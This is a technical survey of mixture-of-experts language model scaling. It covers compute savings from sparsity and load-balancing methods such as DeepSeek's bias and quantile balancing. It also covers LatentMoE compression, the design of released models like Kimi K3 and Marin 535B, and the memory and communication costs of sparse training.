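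Even the multipliers within the measured range depend partly on extrapolation. If a sparse run of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs has a multiplier of 5, the matching dense run would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than any run in the study. The researchers estimated such points from a power law for dense loss that has no constant term for the minimum loss set by the unpredictability of text. Real loss curves flatten as they approach that minimum, so a dense model would probably need more compute than the power law predicts, which would make the multipliers too low.

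Tian and colleagues fitted the formula only to sparse models with multipliers below 6, and it predicted the larger savings of the remaining models well.

The formula gives smaller savings than the Apple curves. At 10²¹ FLOPs and a granularity of 2, it gives a multiplier of 2.5 when one expert in eight is active and 4.2 when one in 32 is, compared with about 3 and 6 to 7 in the results of Abnar and colleagues. Accounting for expert size widens the gap, because the Apple models had experts at least twice as wide, and the formula gives wider experts a smaller multiplier. The two groups also used different data, batch sizes and training lengths, and neither tested which of these accounts for the gap.

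### A test on a trillion tokens

Tian and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model, each trained on a trillion tokens, to test the formula beyond the data it was fitted to. The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, has 384 routed experts in each expert layer and runs 12 of them on each token, along with one shared expert. It has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.855 billion are active.

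The dense model learned faster at first, but the sparse model caught up later. Near the end of training, their losses differed by less than about 0.01. The paper's introduction says the sparse model's final loss was lower, but its detailed account says only that the sparse model nearly matched the dense one. Across 34 benchmarks, the sparse model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. About a third of that lead came from a single coding test, and the dense model scored 12 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

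The measured multiplier, taken as the ratio of active parameters, is about 7.1. The formula predicts 6.5 at the sparse model's own compute budget of about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is a good prediction for a run 17 times larger than the main experiments behind the formula.

Training both models on the same number of tokens does not seem to have distorted the comparison much. The study's allocation formulas give a compute-optimal count of about 230 billion tokens for the sparse model and 330 billion for the dense one. Both were trained on a trillion, about four times the optimum for the sparse model and three times for the dense one.

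The test also suggests that the multiplier grows with the compute budget. If it had stopped growing at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the formula would have given 4.9 for this design, well below the measured 7.1. This is the best single piece of evidence for such growth, because the researchers trained both models instead of extrapolating to one of them. But it is only one pair of models, and showing whether the growth continues would require a second pair at a larger budget.

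### How much each doubling of sparsity saves

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, ran its own experiments before choosing a design for its 2025 model Kimi K2. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), defines sparsity as the number of experts divided by the number that run, so a sparsity of 48 means one expert in 48 runs on each token. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, a model with a sparsity of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 times less than one with a sparsity of 16, and 1.15 times less than one with a sparsity of 32.

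Dividing these figures gives the saving from each step:

| Change in sparsity | Compute saving | Saving per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 1.22× | 1.22× |
| 16 to 32 | 1.21× | 1.21× |
| 32 to 48 | 1.15× | 1.27× |

The last step raises sparsity by only 50%, so a full doubling at the same rate would give a saving of 1.27 times. Unlike the Ant Group formula, these figures show no decline in the benefit of each doubling. But they come from fitted curves, and a small error in one could hide a gradual decline.

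The three groups' results can be compared directly for a fourfold increase in sparsity, from activating one expert in eight to one in 32. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 in the Moonshot experiments. The formula of Tian and colleagues gives a factor of about 1.9 at 10²¹ FLOPs with small experts, and the curves of Abnar and colleagues give slightly more than 2. All of these studies support greater sparsity, but the lowest estimate implies that each doubling saves about a fifth of the compute, while the highest implies nearly a third.

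A developer may lose little by choosing a sparsity slightly off the ideal. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) compared loss across ratios of total to active parameters and found that loss was nearly flat around the best ratio at every budget examined.

### A theory in which the exponents stay the same

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived a mathematical bound in which the loss curves of sparse and dense models have the same slope. The bound applies to a simplified learning problem with squared error, and leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, it is

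error ≤ N_act^(−2β/d) + N_act/n + T·k·log(eM/k)/n.

N_act is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, M the number of experts in a layer and k the number that run on each token. T is the number of layers times the length of the text sequence. The other two quantities describe the problem: β measures how smooth the function to be learned is, and d is the number of dimensions that the data effectively occupy. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient in the Ant Group formula.)

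The first term measures how closely a model with that many active parameters can approximate the right answer. The second is the error from estimating those parameters from limited data. The third is a penalty for the number of ways the router could assign tokens to experts.

When the first two terms are best balanced for a compute budget C, which is proportional to N_act × n, the error falls in proportion to C^(−β/(β + d)), the same exponent as for a dense network. The total number of experts appears only inside a logarithm in the third term, so adding experts can change the height of the error curve but not its slope. If real models behaved this way, the compute multiplier would be the same at every large budget.

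The bound does not establish that they do, because it limits only the worst-case error. The actual error may be much lower and fall faster. In this bound, extra experts can only increase the error, which contradicts nearly all the measurements. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents the result as a conservative baseline and attributes the difference to specialisation among experts, which the analysis leaves out.

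In the paper's own experiments, increasing the pool from 16 to 64 experts, with four running on each token, lowered the validation loss from 2.73 to 2.37, even though it made the third term 58 percent larger. In models with at most eight experts for each active one, the loss did rise with the routing penalty. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger pools helped from the start. Their models were much larger and more carefully tuned, so their result is the better guide to language models in use.

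### Whether the saving grows with the budget

The Ant Group formula implies that sparser models gain more from scale. For a model that activates 3.1 percent of its experts at a granularity of 12, the multiplier grows by 26 percent with each tenfold increase in the budget, which corresponds to a loss curve about 10 percent steeper than the dense model's. At an activation ratio of 25 percent, the multiplier grows by only 11 percent.

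The scaling law of Sarkar and colleagues leads to the opposite forecast. It predicts loss from total parameters N, tokens D, the share of inactive parameters S, and granularity G, as Krajewski and colleagues define it:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ G^η) + e.

The third term contains neither N nor D, so more compute cannot reduce it. It adds 0.20 to the loss when half the parameters are inactive and 0.30 when 98 percent are. At moderate budgets, the sparser model still reaches a lower loss because it can have many more total parameters. At larger budgets, there is less loss left to remove, so the fixed penalty matters more.

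With the published coefficients, a granularity of 4 and the best model size for each budget, the compute saved by a model with 98 percent of its parameters inactive, relative to one with 50 percent inactive, is:

| Budget of the sparser model | Loss at 98% inactive | Loss at 50% inactive, same budget | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.88 | 2.07 | 6.0× |
| 10²² FLOPs | 1.53 | 1.64 | 4.3× |
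| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.7× |

Sarkar and colleagues warn that their data determine most of the coefficients only in combination, including the two that set the fixed penalty. Other values could fit their runs about equally well and give a different forecast at 10²⁴ FLOPs, so it would be a mistake to read this decline as a finding, and they do not present it as one.

The laws disagree partly because the researchers chose different equations before fitting them. Tian and colleagues' formula allows the multiplier to grow without limit as the budget rises, while Sarkar and colleagues' equation includes a penalty for sparsity that more compute cannot remove. Both can fit small runs closely, yet their predictions can differ by a large factor at the budgets of major developers.

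| Source | Models compared | Change in the multiplier per tenfold increase in budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 3.1% of experts active, and dense | +26% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | small experts, and dense | about +8% |
| Zoubeirou a Mayaki | sparse and dense, worst-case bound | none |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 98% and 50% of parameters inactive | −15% to −21% |

The most direct measurements suggest that the multiplier grows with compute, at least within the range tested. The Apple runs showed roughly equal drops in loss at budgets up to 10²¹ FLOPs, and the trillion-token test at 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs gave a larger multiplier than the smaller runs would predict if it stayed constant. Above about 10²² FLOPs, these studies include no paired sparse and dense runs, so the answer depends on which equation one extrapolates.

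### Separating sparsity, granularity and budget

The Ant Group formula can divide a predicted improvement into its sources. The first worked design, with the larger budget of 10²⁴ FLOPs, has a multiplier of 11.5. The less sparse design with larger experts has a multiplier of 2.1 at 10²² FLOPs. Changing one feature at a time gives:

| Change | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
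| Activation ratio from 25% to 3.1% | 2.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Granularity from 2 to 12 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Budget from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOPs | 7.2 | 11.5 | 1.6 |

Sparsity contributes the most, and its benefit is well established because every study that let the total number of parameters grow found one. The size of the benefit is less certain. The factor of 2.6 covers three halvings of the activation ratio, and it would be 1.8 at the rate of about 1.2 per halving in the Moonshot experiments. Reducing the ratio below 3.1 percent still helps, but the formula gives only another factor of 1.6 for the next two halvings, which require storing four times as many experts.

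Granularity offers a smaller gain, and mostly a one-time one, because cutting experts further stops helping once the loss reaches the bottom of its shallow U-shaped curve. Sarkar and colleagues saw a similar limit, with loss falling until experts were a quarter of the full size and then staying flat or rising slightly. In their runs, small experts also helped more in sparser models. The same is true in the formula, where going from a granularity of 2 to 12 at an activation ratio of 25 percent would multiply the saving by only 1.15. Part of the gain from granularity therefore depends on combining it with sparsity, and the factors in the table would change if the steps came in a different order.

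The factor of 1.6 from a larger budget requires no new design. If the formula held, a developer could raise the multiplier from 7.2 to 11.5 by training a hundred times longer or on a larger scale, with the same activation ratio and expert size. But this factor is the least certain of the three, since it comes entirely from extrapolation, and the equation of Sarkar and colleagues gives a loss instead of a gain.

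The best balance between experts and attention may also change with the training budget. In *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied how the arithmetic on each token was split between the two. According to their fitted law, each tenfold increase in compute raises the best ratio of expert to attention arithmetic by about 43 percent when one expert in eight runs and by about 31 percent when one in 32 runs. Tian and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, had found that attention could take anywhere from 20 to 50 percent of the arithmetic with little effect on loss. A developer who scales up a model without rebalancing it would probably lose only a small part of the saving, as long as attention stays within that range.

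## 2024 to 2026: how sparse released models have become

The largest openly published models now run about 2 percent of a layer's routed experts on each token. That share fell quickly from 25 percent in Mixtral, in December 2023, to 3.8 percent in DeepSeek-V2 five months later, and reached 2.1 percent in Kimi K2 in July 2025. Kimi K3 appeared a year later with nearly three times as many parameters and runs a similar share, 1.8 percent.

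In the table below, the activation ratio counts only routed experts, and shared experts have their own column. The active share is the fraction of the model's total parameters that one token uses.

| Model | Date | Total | Active | Active share | Experts chosen | Shared | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dec 2023 | 47B | 13B | 28% | 2 of 8 | 0 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236B | 21B | 8.9% | 6 of 160 | 2 | 3.8% |
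| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B | 37B | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Apr 2025 | 109B | 17B | 15.6% | 1 of 16 | 1 | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 400B | 17B | 4.3% | 1 of 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 235B | 22B | 9.4% | 8 of 128 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1.04T | 32.6B | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | 1 | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117B | 5.1B | 4.4% | 4 of 128 | 0 | 3.1% |
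| Qwen3-Next-80B | Sep 2025 | 80B | 3B | 3.8% | 10 of 512 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Marin 535B | Nov 2026 | 535B | 23B | 4.3% | 8 of 384 | 2 | 2.1% |

Mixtral's sizes come from Deng (2026), in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3*, and DeepSeek-V3's come from the blog post *Mixture of Experts*. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Kimi K2, and the *Kimi K3* model card gives the figures for its successor. Dial (2026) describes the layout of the Marin model in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. The developers of DeepSeek-V2, Llama 4, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next published the figures for those models.

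Llama 4 Maverick has by far the lowest activation ratio, but it sends each token to only one routed expert. Counting its shared expert too would double the ratio to 1.6 percent.

The active share can rise while the activation ratio falls, as happened between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Each of Kimi K3's routed experts has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the routed experts hold about 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. The 16 experts chosen in each layer account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. Attention, the shared experts and the other parts that run on every token make up the rest, and lowering the activation ratio does not shrink them.

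Other releases of 2026 fall in the same range. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, or 3.1 percent, according to a comparison by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, or 3.3 percent. Two models from November 2026 are no sparser by this measure. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the same total and active parameter counts as Qwen3-Next, and the larger sparse model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters, or 6.1 percent.

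### Where the designs agree and where they differ

Most large models of 2026 share a basic design, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*. A router sends each token to a fixed number of small experts, some method balances the load over a large batch, and the training software overlaps communication with arithmetic. Layers with a million experts remain impractical because fetching so many small weight matrices and searching among them is too inefficient.

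Developers still disagree about shared experts. Mixtral, Qwen3 and gpt-oss have none, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have kept at least one in every model in the table. The Qwen team dropped shared experts in Qwen3 and brought one back in Qwen3-Next. The later Qwen 3.5 122B also has one, plus 256 routed experts of which 8 run, according to a user's forum post, *A Faster (maybe better?) Qwen 3.5 122B*. These reversals fit the experiments of 2024 and 2025, in which a shared expert helped slightly in some tests and hurt slightly in others.

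Developers also made their models sparser in different ways. After its experiments had shown lower loss at higher sparsity, Moonshot gave Kimi K2 384 experts, up from DeepSeek-V3's 256, and kept the number chosen for each token at 8 (*Read on Kimi-K2*, 2025). Kimi K3 changed both numbers.

K2-Horizon keeps ordinary dense blocks in its first three layers and Kimi K3 in its first layer, while the Marin model uses experts from the first layer on. Developers leave early layers dense because of load balancing, which becomes harder as the number of experts grows.

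### DeepSeek-V3's adjustable bias

To avoid the trade-offs of a balancing penalty, DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a method that stays out of the training loss. Su (2026), in *MoE World Tour*, describes it as follows:

1. Each expert has a bias, a number that the layer adds to the expert's router score when it picks the top experts.
2. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by the original score, without the bias. The bias therefore affects which experts run but not how much each one contributes.
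3. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed step and raises the bias of every underused one by the same step.

In symbols, the update is bᵢ ← bᵢ − γ · sign(Fᵢ − 1/n), where Fᵢ is expert i's share of all assignments, n is the number of experts, and γ is the step size. DeepSeek recommends a γ of 0.001.

Take an invented batch of four tokens and two experts, A and B, with one expert per token.

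| Token | Score for A | Score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All four tokens go to A, whose share is 1 when it should be 0.5. The first update sets A's bias to −0.001 and B's to +0.001, which cuts A's lead on every token by 0.002. If similar batches keep coming and the scores stay the same, token 3 switches to B after about 50 updates and token 2 after about 150. Each expert then has two tokens, and the biases stop moving. B's output for token 3 is still weighted by its original score of 0.6.

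Most of the trouble comes from the fixed step size, which gives a badly overloaded expert the same correction as a slightly overloaded one. A step of 0.001 suits the scores between 0 and 1 that DeepSeek's router produces with a sigmoid function, but a different function would need a different step. Su adds that some layers remain hard to balance even with sigmoid scores, particularly the first few and those in models with very many experts. Many developers leave the first layers dense for this reason.

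Some teams use the bias and the penalty together. For its larger models, *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) combined DeepSeek's bias with a penalty weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of the Switch Transformer's.

### Quantile balancing: an exact quota for each expert

Quantile balancing calculates the bias that would give each expert its quota, instead of using a fixed step. Su starts with the problem of assigning a batch of m tokens to n experts so that the total router score is as high as possible. Each token must get exactly k experts, and each expert must get exactly mk/n tokens. The router's score for token i and expert j is sᵢⱼ.

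The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price to each condition. Here that means a threshold αᵢ for each token and a price βⱼ for each expert, and token i uses expert j whenever

sᵢⱼ − αᵢ − βⱼ > 0.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. One holds the experts' offsets βⱼ fixed and sets each token's threshold αᵢ to its best value, the (k + 1)th largest of sᵢⱼ − βⱼ, because exactly k experts then exceed it. The other holds the thresholds fixed and sets each expert's offset to its best value, the (mk/n + 1)th largest of sᵢⱼ − αᵢ, because exactly mk/n tokens then exceed it. Both steps pick the value that separates the top fraction k/n from the rest. This value is a quantile, which gives the method its name.

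For the four tokens above, the prices start at zero, so each token's threshold is its second-best score, the one for B. Subtracting the thresholds from A's scores gives A's leads: 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. A's quota is two tokens, so its price is the third largest lead, 0.3, and B's price is zero. Subtracting 0.3 from A's scores keeps tokens 1 and 4 with A, moves token 3 to B and leaves token 2 tied. Giving token 2 to B fills both quotas. This single calculation does what took the fixed step about 150 updates. Such ties hardly matter in a batch of millions of tokens.

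The finished model needs only one number per expert to adjust the routing scores, so it can route tokens one at a time as it generates text. This is hard when experts select their own tokens.

The calculation runs once per training step, starting from the previous expert biases. Su insists on routing each batch with the old biases and updating them afterwards. Otherwise the choice of experts for one token would depend on later tokens, and a large model might learn to exploit even that small leak of information about the text it is supposed to predict. Finding an exact quantile over millions of tokens spread across many chips is slow, so Su averages the quantiles of smaller groups of tokens, while Marin's version sorts the scores into histogram bins.

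Su based the method on an earlier algorithm that could lower an expert's routing score but not raise it. In Su's tests, that restriction reduced the load on overused experts but failed to bring underused ones into use. Without it, quantile balancing spread the load evenly even in the first expert layer of a model with no dense layers. The new method shows no significant advantage in layers that DeepSeek's rule already balances, so its value is in making extreme designs trainable. A later article in the *MoE World Tour* series lets the number of experts vary from token to token instead of fixing it at k. The score adjustments then come from one quantile calculation, with no alternation.

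### LatentMoE: smaller tokens, more experts

Even when tokens are spread evenly across experts, a mixture-of-experts layer can be slow if it spends its time moving data. Elango and colleagues at NVIDIA estimated that when Qwen3-235B serves many users at once on 64 of the company's recent chips, sending tokens to their experts and back takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. The amount of data sent depends on how many experts process each token and how wide the token's vector is. Using fewer experts per token or shrinking the experts' hidden layers would probably make the model worse, so the researchers shrank the vector.

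A LatentMoE layer works in four steps:

1. The router scores the experts using the token's full vector.
2. A matrix that all the routed experts share compresses the vector, for example from 4,096 numbers to 1,024.
3. The chosen experts process the compressed vector. Their hidden layers are as wide as before, but their weight matrices are only a quarter of the size.
4. A second shared matrix expands the combined result to full width. Shared experts skip the compression and work on the original vector.

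Because each expert is a quarter of the size, the layer can hold four times as many without storing more parameters. A developer can then use the same number of experts per token as before, which reduces the arithmetic, or use four times as many, which keeps it about the same. Elango and colleagues tested both versions against an ordinary sparse model, training each on 300 billion tokens.

| | Ordinary experts | Compressed, same number chosen | Compressed, four times as many chosen |
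|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen | 6 of 128 | 6 of 512 | 24 of 512 |
| Parameters per expert | 22.0 million | 5.5 million | 5.5 million |
| Numbers sent out per token | 24,576 | 6,144 | 24,576 |
| Total parameters | 94.4 billion | 94.8 billion | 94.8 billion |
| Active parameters | 8.47 billion | 5.62 billion | 8.44 billion |
| MMLU score | 58.95 | 61.06 | 62.23 |
| Mathematics score | 64.39 | 63.61 | 64.88 |

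The version that activated 6 of 512 experts matched the ordinary sparse model's validation loss with a third fewer active parameters. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the compute multiplier is about 1.5. In a second pair of models, which replaced most attention layers with an alternative that needs less compute and trained on a trillion tokens, the compressed model reached similar benchmark scores with 27 percent fewer active parameters, a multiplier of about 1.4. All the models used settings tuned for the ordinary ones, which may have worsened the compressed models' results.

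Part of this gain comes from ordinary sparsity. Choosing 6 experts from 512 instead of 128 lowers the activation ratio from 4.7 percent to 1.2 percent. Because the experts are smaller, the total number of parameters stays the same, so the model becomes sparser without needing more memory.

Compression preserves quality only up to a point, which was fourfold in tests on a model with 16 billion parameters. However, compressing the vector fourfold without adding experts raised the loss markedly. The extra matrices also take time. In a speed test on two H100 chips, the version that chose four times as many experts was about 6 percent slower than the ordinary model with 128 requests at once and 12 percent slower with a single request.

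NVIDIA adopted the design for its Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models. For each token, Ultra activates 22 of its 512 experts, an activation ratio of 4.3 percent, and 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters. It is much less sparse than Kimi K2, and NVIDIA seems to have used the design's savings to run more experts per token.

### Kimi K3's version

Kimi K3 compresses each token's vector by half, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. Moonshot's model team, Kimi (2026), calls routing and optimization "first-order challenges" at this level of sparsity. The compression and expansion matrices lengthen the chain of calculations, so intermediate values can grow out of control. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot added normalization layers, which rescale the values at key points, and an activation function that limits large ones. Balancing 896 experts is also difficult, and Moonshot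 uses quantile balancing to do it. The company calls the whole design Stable LatentMoE.

The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the model's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times Kimi K2's. That figure includes the effects of new attention layers, new connections between layers, and refined training and data recipes, as well as Stable LatentMoE.

Kimi K3's lower activation ratio can explain only a small part of its efficiency gain over Kimi K2. Halving the token vector as NVIDIA recommends would have turned K2's 8 active experts out of 384 into 16 out of 768, still one in 48. K3 runs 16 out of 896, or one in 56. The highest saving in Moonshot's earlier experiments was 1.27 times per doubling of sparsity, and at that rate the change from one in 48 to one in 56 gives a multiplier of about 1.05. The formula of Tian and colleagues gives about 1.07.

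The compression probably contributed more. Elango and colleagues estimated its benefit for a model like Kimi K2 without training one. They converted the gain on MMLU into an equivalent increase in model size and concluded that an ordinary Kimi K2 would need about 1.35 trillion parameters to match the compressed version. They modelled the larger Kimi K2 by raising the number of layers from 61 to 80, which would add about 30 percent to the arithmetic per token. Together with the effect of the lower activation ratio, this gives a factor of roughly 1.4 and leaves about 1.8 for attention, the connections between layers, training methods and data. This split is very rough because the conversion rests on a single multiple-choice test, but it suggests that changes unrelated to the expert layers produced more than half of the improvement.

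### Marin's open record

Companies rarely explain in detail how they chose a level of sparsity. Marin is an open project that began at Stanford and is now part of Open Athena, an organization for open AI research. It published its code, decisions and failed experiments while training a model with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. The run lasted from August to 5 November 2026 and used 18 trillion tokens.

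Memory initially limited how sparse the model could be. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains that the team had planned for 360 billion total parameters, the most it could fit on one rack of chips with its original software. That software spread all the weights over the chips and gathered each layer's weights whenever a chip needed them. The team then switched to keeping each expert on a fixed chip and sending tokens to it, which made room for 535 billion parameters with the same number active. Experts had held about 97 percent of the weights in the smaller design. If all the added parameters went into extra experts, Moonshot's rates of 1.2 to 1.27 per doubling of sparsity imply a training-efficiency multiplier of 1.11 to 1.15.

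Marin adopted LatentMoE for a similar reason. Halving the token vector from 6,144 to 3,072 numbers halved the traffic to and from the experts. Moonshot had used this compression to run more experts per token. Marin kept the number at 8, as in Kimi K2, and so saved communication and arithmetic instead.

The Marin team also kept the two shared experts to lower the risk from dropped assignments of tokens to experts, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Marin's software gives each expert a fixed capacity, and in the main run it dropped the assignments that exceeded this limit, about 3.4 percent of the total. A token that loses a routed expert still passes through the shared ones. The studies of 2024 and 2025 tested a separate question, whether shared experts lower the loss under ideal conditions.

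Time mattered as much as memory, because the team had 768 chips from mid-July and wanted the best possible model by December. Dial lists about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. Each week the team asked whether another week of tuning for speed would produce a better model than launching at once. The team gave more weight to a design's actual training speed than to its learning efficiency.

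Two earlier sparse models had trained without sudden jumps in loss and finished within 1 percent of the predicted loss. That evidence would not have applied to a very different design, so the team required a bigger advantage from unfamiliar ideas. It also wanted a model similar to those in the literature, so that later work on reinforcement learning could build on published results.

The team used smaller runs mainly to find faults. It trained four models with 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1 percent of the final run's compute, and noticed abnormal gradients. Runs that continued far past the compute-optimal number of tokens became unstable unless the loss included a penalty on large output scores, so the team kept that penalty. The team also varied the learning rate of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. At the original rate,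 the largest spike in their gradients was about 6 times the median. Raising the rate by 20 percent increased the spike to 60 times the median, and raising it by 40 percent increased it to 700 times. The original setting had looked fine, but these results led the team to move the embeddings to a different optimizer.

Marin's earlier models also offer a rare comparison of sparse and dense training above 10²² FLOPs. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports on a sparse model with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters, trained with about 10²³ FLOPs. It was 6.7 times as efficient as the project's dense recipe in theory and 3.6 times as efficient in practice on Google's TPU v4 chips. The largest dense model in that series used 10²³ FLOPs, so the dense side of the comparison must be extrapolated. The extrapolation is fairly trustworthy, since the team's scaling laws have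 predicted the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent. However, the factor of 6.7 compares two whole recipes, so it includes the effect of any improvements in the newer one besides sparsity.

### What a configuration shows about the saving

The table of released models contains no compute multipliers, and none can be worked out from it, because most developers never train a matching dense model. The comparisons they publish are usually with older models that differ in several other ways.

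Marin's Snowball model has 67 billion total parameters and 2 billion active ones. Feuer (2026) reports in *Post-Training in the Open* that, before any further training, Snowball beat the project's dense 32-billion-parameter model on the tests published with that model, using a tenth of the FLOPs. But the comparison uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Marin also improved its methods between the two models, so the tenfold saving comes from both sparsity and those improvements.

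The choice of configuration also depends on factors that the multiplier leaves out. A company that expects to serve billions of requests may accept a higher training loss for a model that runs faster. A laboratory with little memory per chip may choose fewer experts than it would based on loss curves alone, and one with a fixed deadline may copy a design it knows is stable. Marin's published record shows that memory, communication, stability and the schedule all affected the design of one model. Another team with the same loss curves but different chips might reasonably have chosen half or twice as many experts.

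Still, the choices are evidence of what developers think is worth paying for. Their activation ratios fell by a factor of eight between Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, and no team would have bought the memory for so many idle experts without expecting a substantial saving. The much smaller changes since Kimi K2 suggest that developers see less to gain from halving the ratio again, which is consistent with the diminishing returns in Tian and colleagues' formula. The slowdown could also mean that sparser models still do better on the loss curves, but memory and communication have become the binding limits.

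### What closed laboratories have disclosed

Companies that keep their best models closed have published much less. Microsoft is among the more open of these. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a sparse model that uses 35 billion of its trillion parameters, or 3.5 percent, close to the share in open models of the same year. Google has said that its Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 models are sparse mixtures of experts but has not given their sizes.

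OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its flagship models since GPT-4, according to Digital Applied. A widely repeated estimate is that GPT-5.5 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which 110 billion, or 6 percent, are active. People inferred those numbers from the speed and behaviour of OpenAI's service, so they are closer to rumour than measurement. The open gpt-oss models show that OpenAI can train sparse models, but they are small and meant for other people's hardware, so they are weak evidence of how sparse its largest models are. The levelling-off near 2 percent is therefore established only for open models.

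## 2024 to 2026: memory, data, communication and reasoning costs

A sparse model that reaches a given loss with a seventh of the arithmetic costs more than a seventh as much to train, because it stores more parameters than the dense model it replaces, its chips spend more time exchanging data, and it needs nearly as much text. In two open projects that reported savings in both arithmetic and time, the factor saved in time was between half and two thirds of the factor saved in arithmetic. Muennighoff and colleagues reported a threefold saving in FLOPs and a roughly twofold saving in training time. By Hall's figures, Marin's 129-billion-parameter model saved 6.7-fold in FLOPs and 3.6-fold in training time.

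### What idle experts cost in memory

Training with common settings takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, according to Wojdyla, to hold the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight, and the optimizer's running averages. By this count, Marin's 535-billion-parameter model needs about 8.6 terabytes, while a dense model with the same 23 billion active parameters would need 0.4. Tian and colleagues' sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, matched a dense model using a seventh of the compute, but it stores 2.9 times as many parameters.

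How much this matters depends on how the chips are connected. Marin's 768 chips have about 150 terabytes of memory in total, far more than the model needs. But the links between racks carry only an eighteenth as much data per second as the links within a rack, so the team planned its model around a single rack. The 64 working chips in a rack have 12.7 terabytes of memory, which must also hold intermediate results and communication buffers.

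Sparse models can still outperform dense models with the same memory, because they can train on more tokens with the same compute. Training a dense model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The same compute can train a sparse model with 8 billion total and 2 billion active parameters on 640 billion tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a single law for active parameters, experts and tokens, and concluded that sparse models can be more memory-efficient than dense ones.

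The sparse model's advantage at equal memory probably shrinks with very long training. Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity at a fixed total size falls as the compute budget grows. Once both models have been trained on plenty of text, more tokens help little, and the dense model's greater computation per token matters more.

Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, looked for the best layout when a developer has a limit on both total and active parameters. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens and fitted

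loss ∝ N^(−0.052) × s^0.018 × E^0.005,

where N is the number of total parameters, E the number of experts in a layer, and s the number of experts divided by the number chosen. Doubling the total parameters lowers the loss by 3.5 percent. Halving the number of experts chosen, with the total fixed, raises it by 1.3 percent. A developer could make up for that with 27 percent more total parameters.

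The small penalty for having more experts, E^0.005, arises because experts take up memory that the rest of the model could use. In these models, total parameters are roughly proportional to 4 + 3E/g for layers of a given size, where the 4 stands for attention and g is the model's width divided by an expert's hidden width. Active parameters follow the same formula, with the number of chosen experts in place of E. The table compares two layouts with g = 4.

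| | 8 of 128 experts | 16 of 256 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation ratio | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Total, relative to layer size | 100 | 196 |
| Active, relative to layer size | 10 | 16 |
| Active share | 10% | 8.2% |

Fitting the second layout into the same memory requires a shallower or narrower model, which does less arithmetic per token. Liew and colleagues trained both layouts at several model and dataset sizes, and the one with 128 experts did consistently better.

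They recommend using as many total parameters as memory allows and running as many experts per token as the limit on active parameters allows. Studies with a fixed FLOP budget recommend running a smaller share of the experts. The two recommendations are compatible because a FLOP budget does not limit memory, while under a memory limit every idle parameter takes up space that an active one could use. The fitted exponents may not hold for large models, since the experiments were small and used one training length.

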